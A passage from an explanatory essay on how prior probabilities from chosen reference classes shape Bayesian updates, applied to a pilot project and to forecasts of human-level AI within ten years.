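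The starting estimate still matters after the update. The same pilot would raise a 5% estimate to only 17%, but a 48% estimate to 79%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the project because they chose different reference classes.

The same arithmetic clarifies disputes about human-level AI. To reach 50%, someone who starts with Laplace's 12% for the next ten years needs evidence about seven times as likely if human-level AI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. Someone who starts with 2.6% needs evidence 37 times as likely. Whether today's systems provide such evidence depends on how surprising they would be if human-level AI were still more than ten years away. Anyone who has already used the growth of computing power to define the trials can't count it again as evidence.
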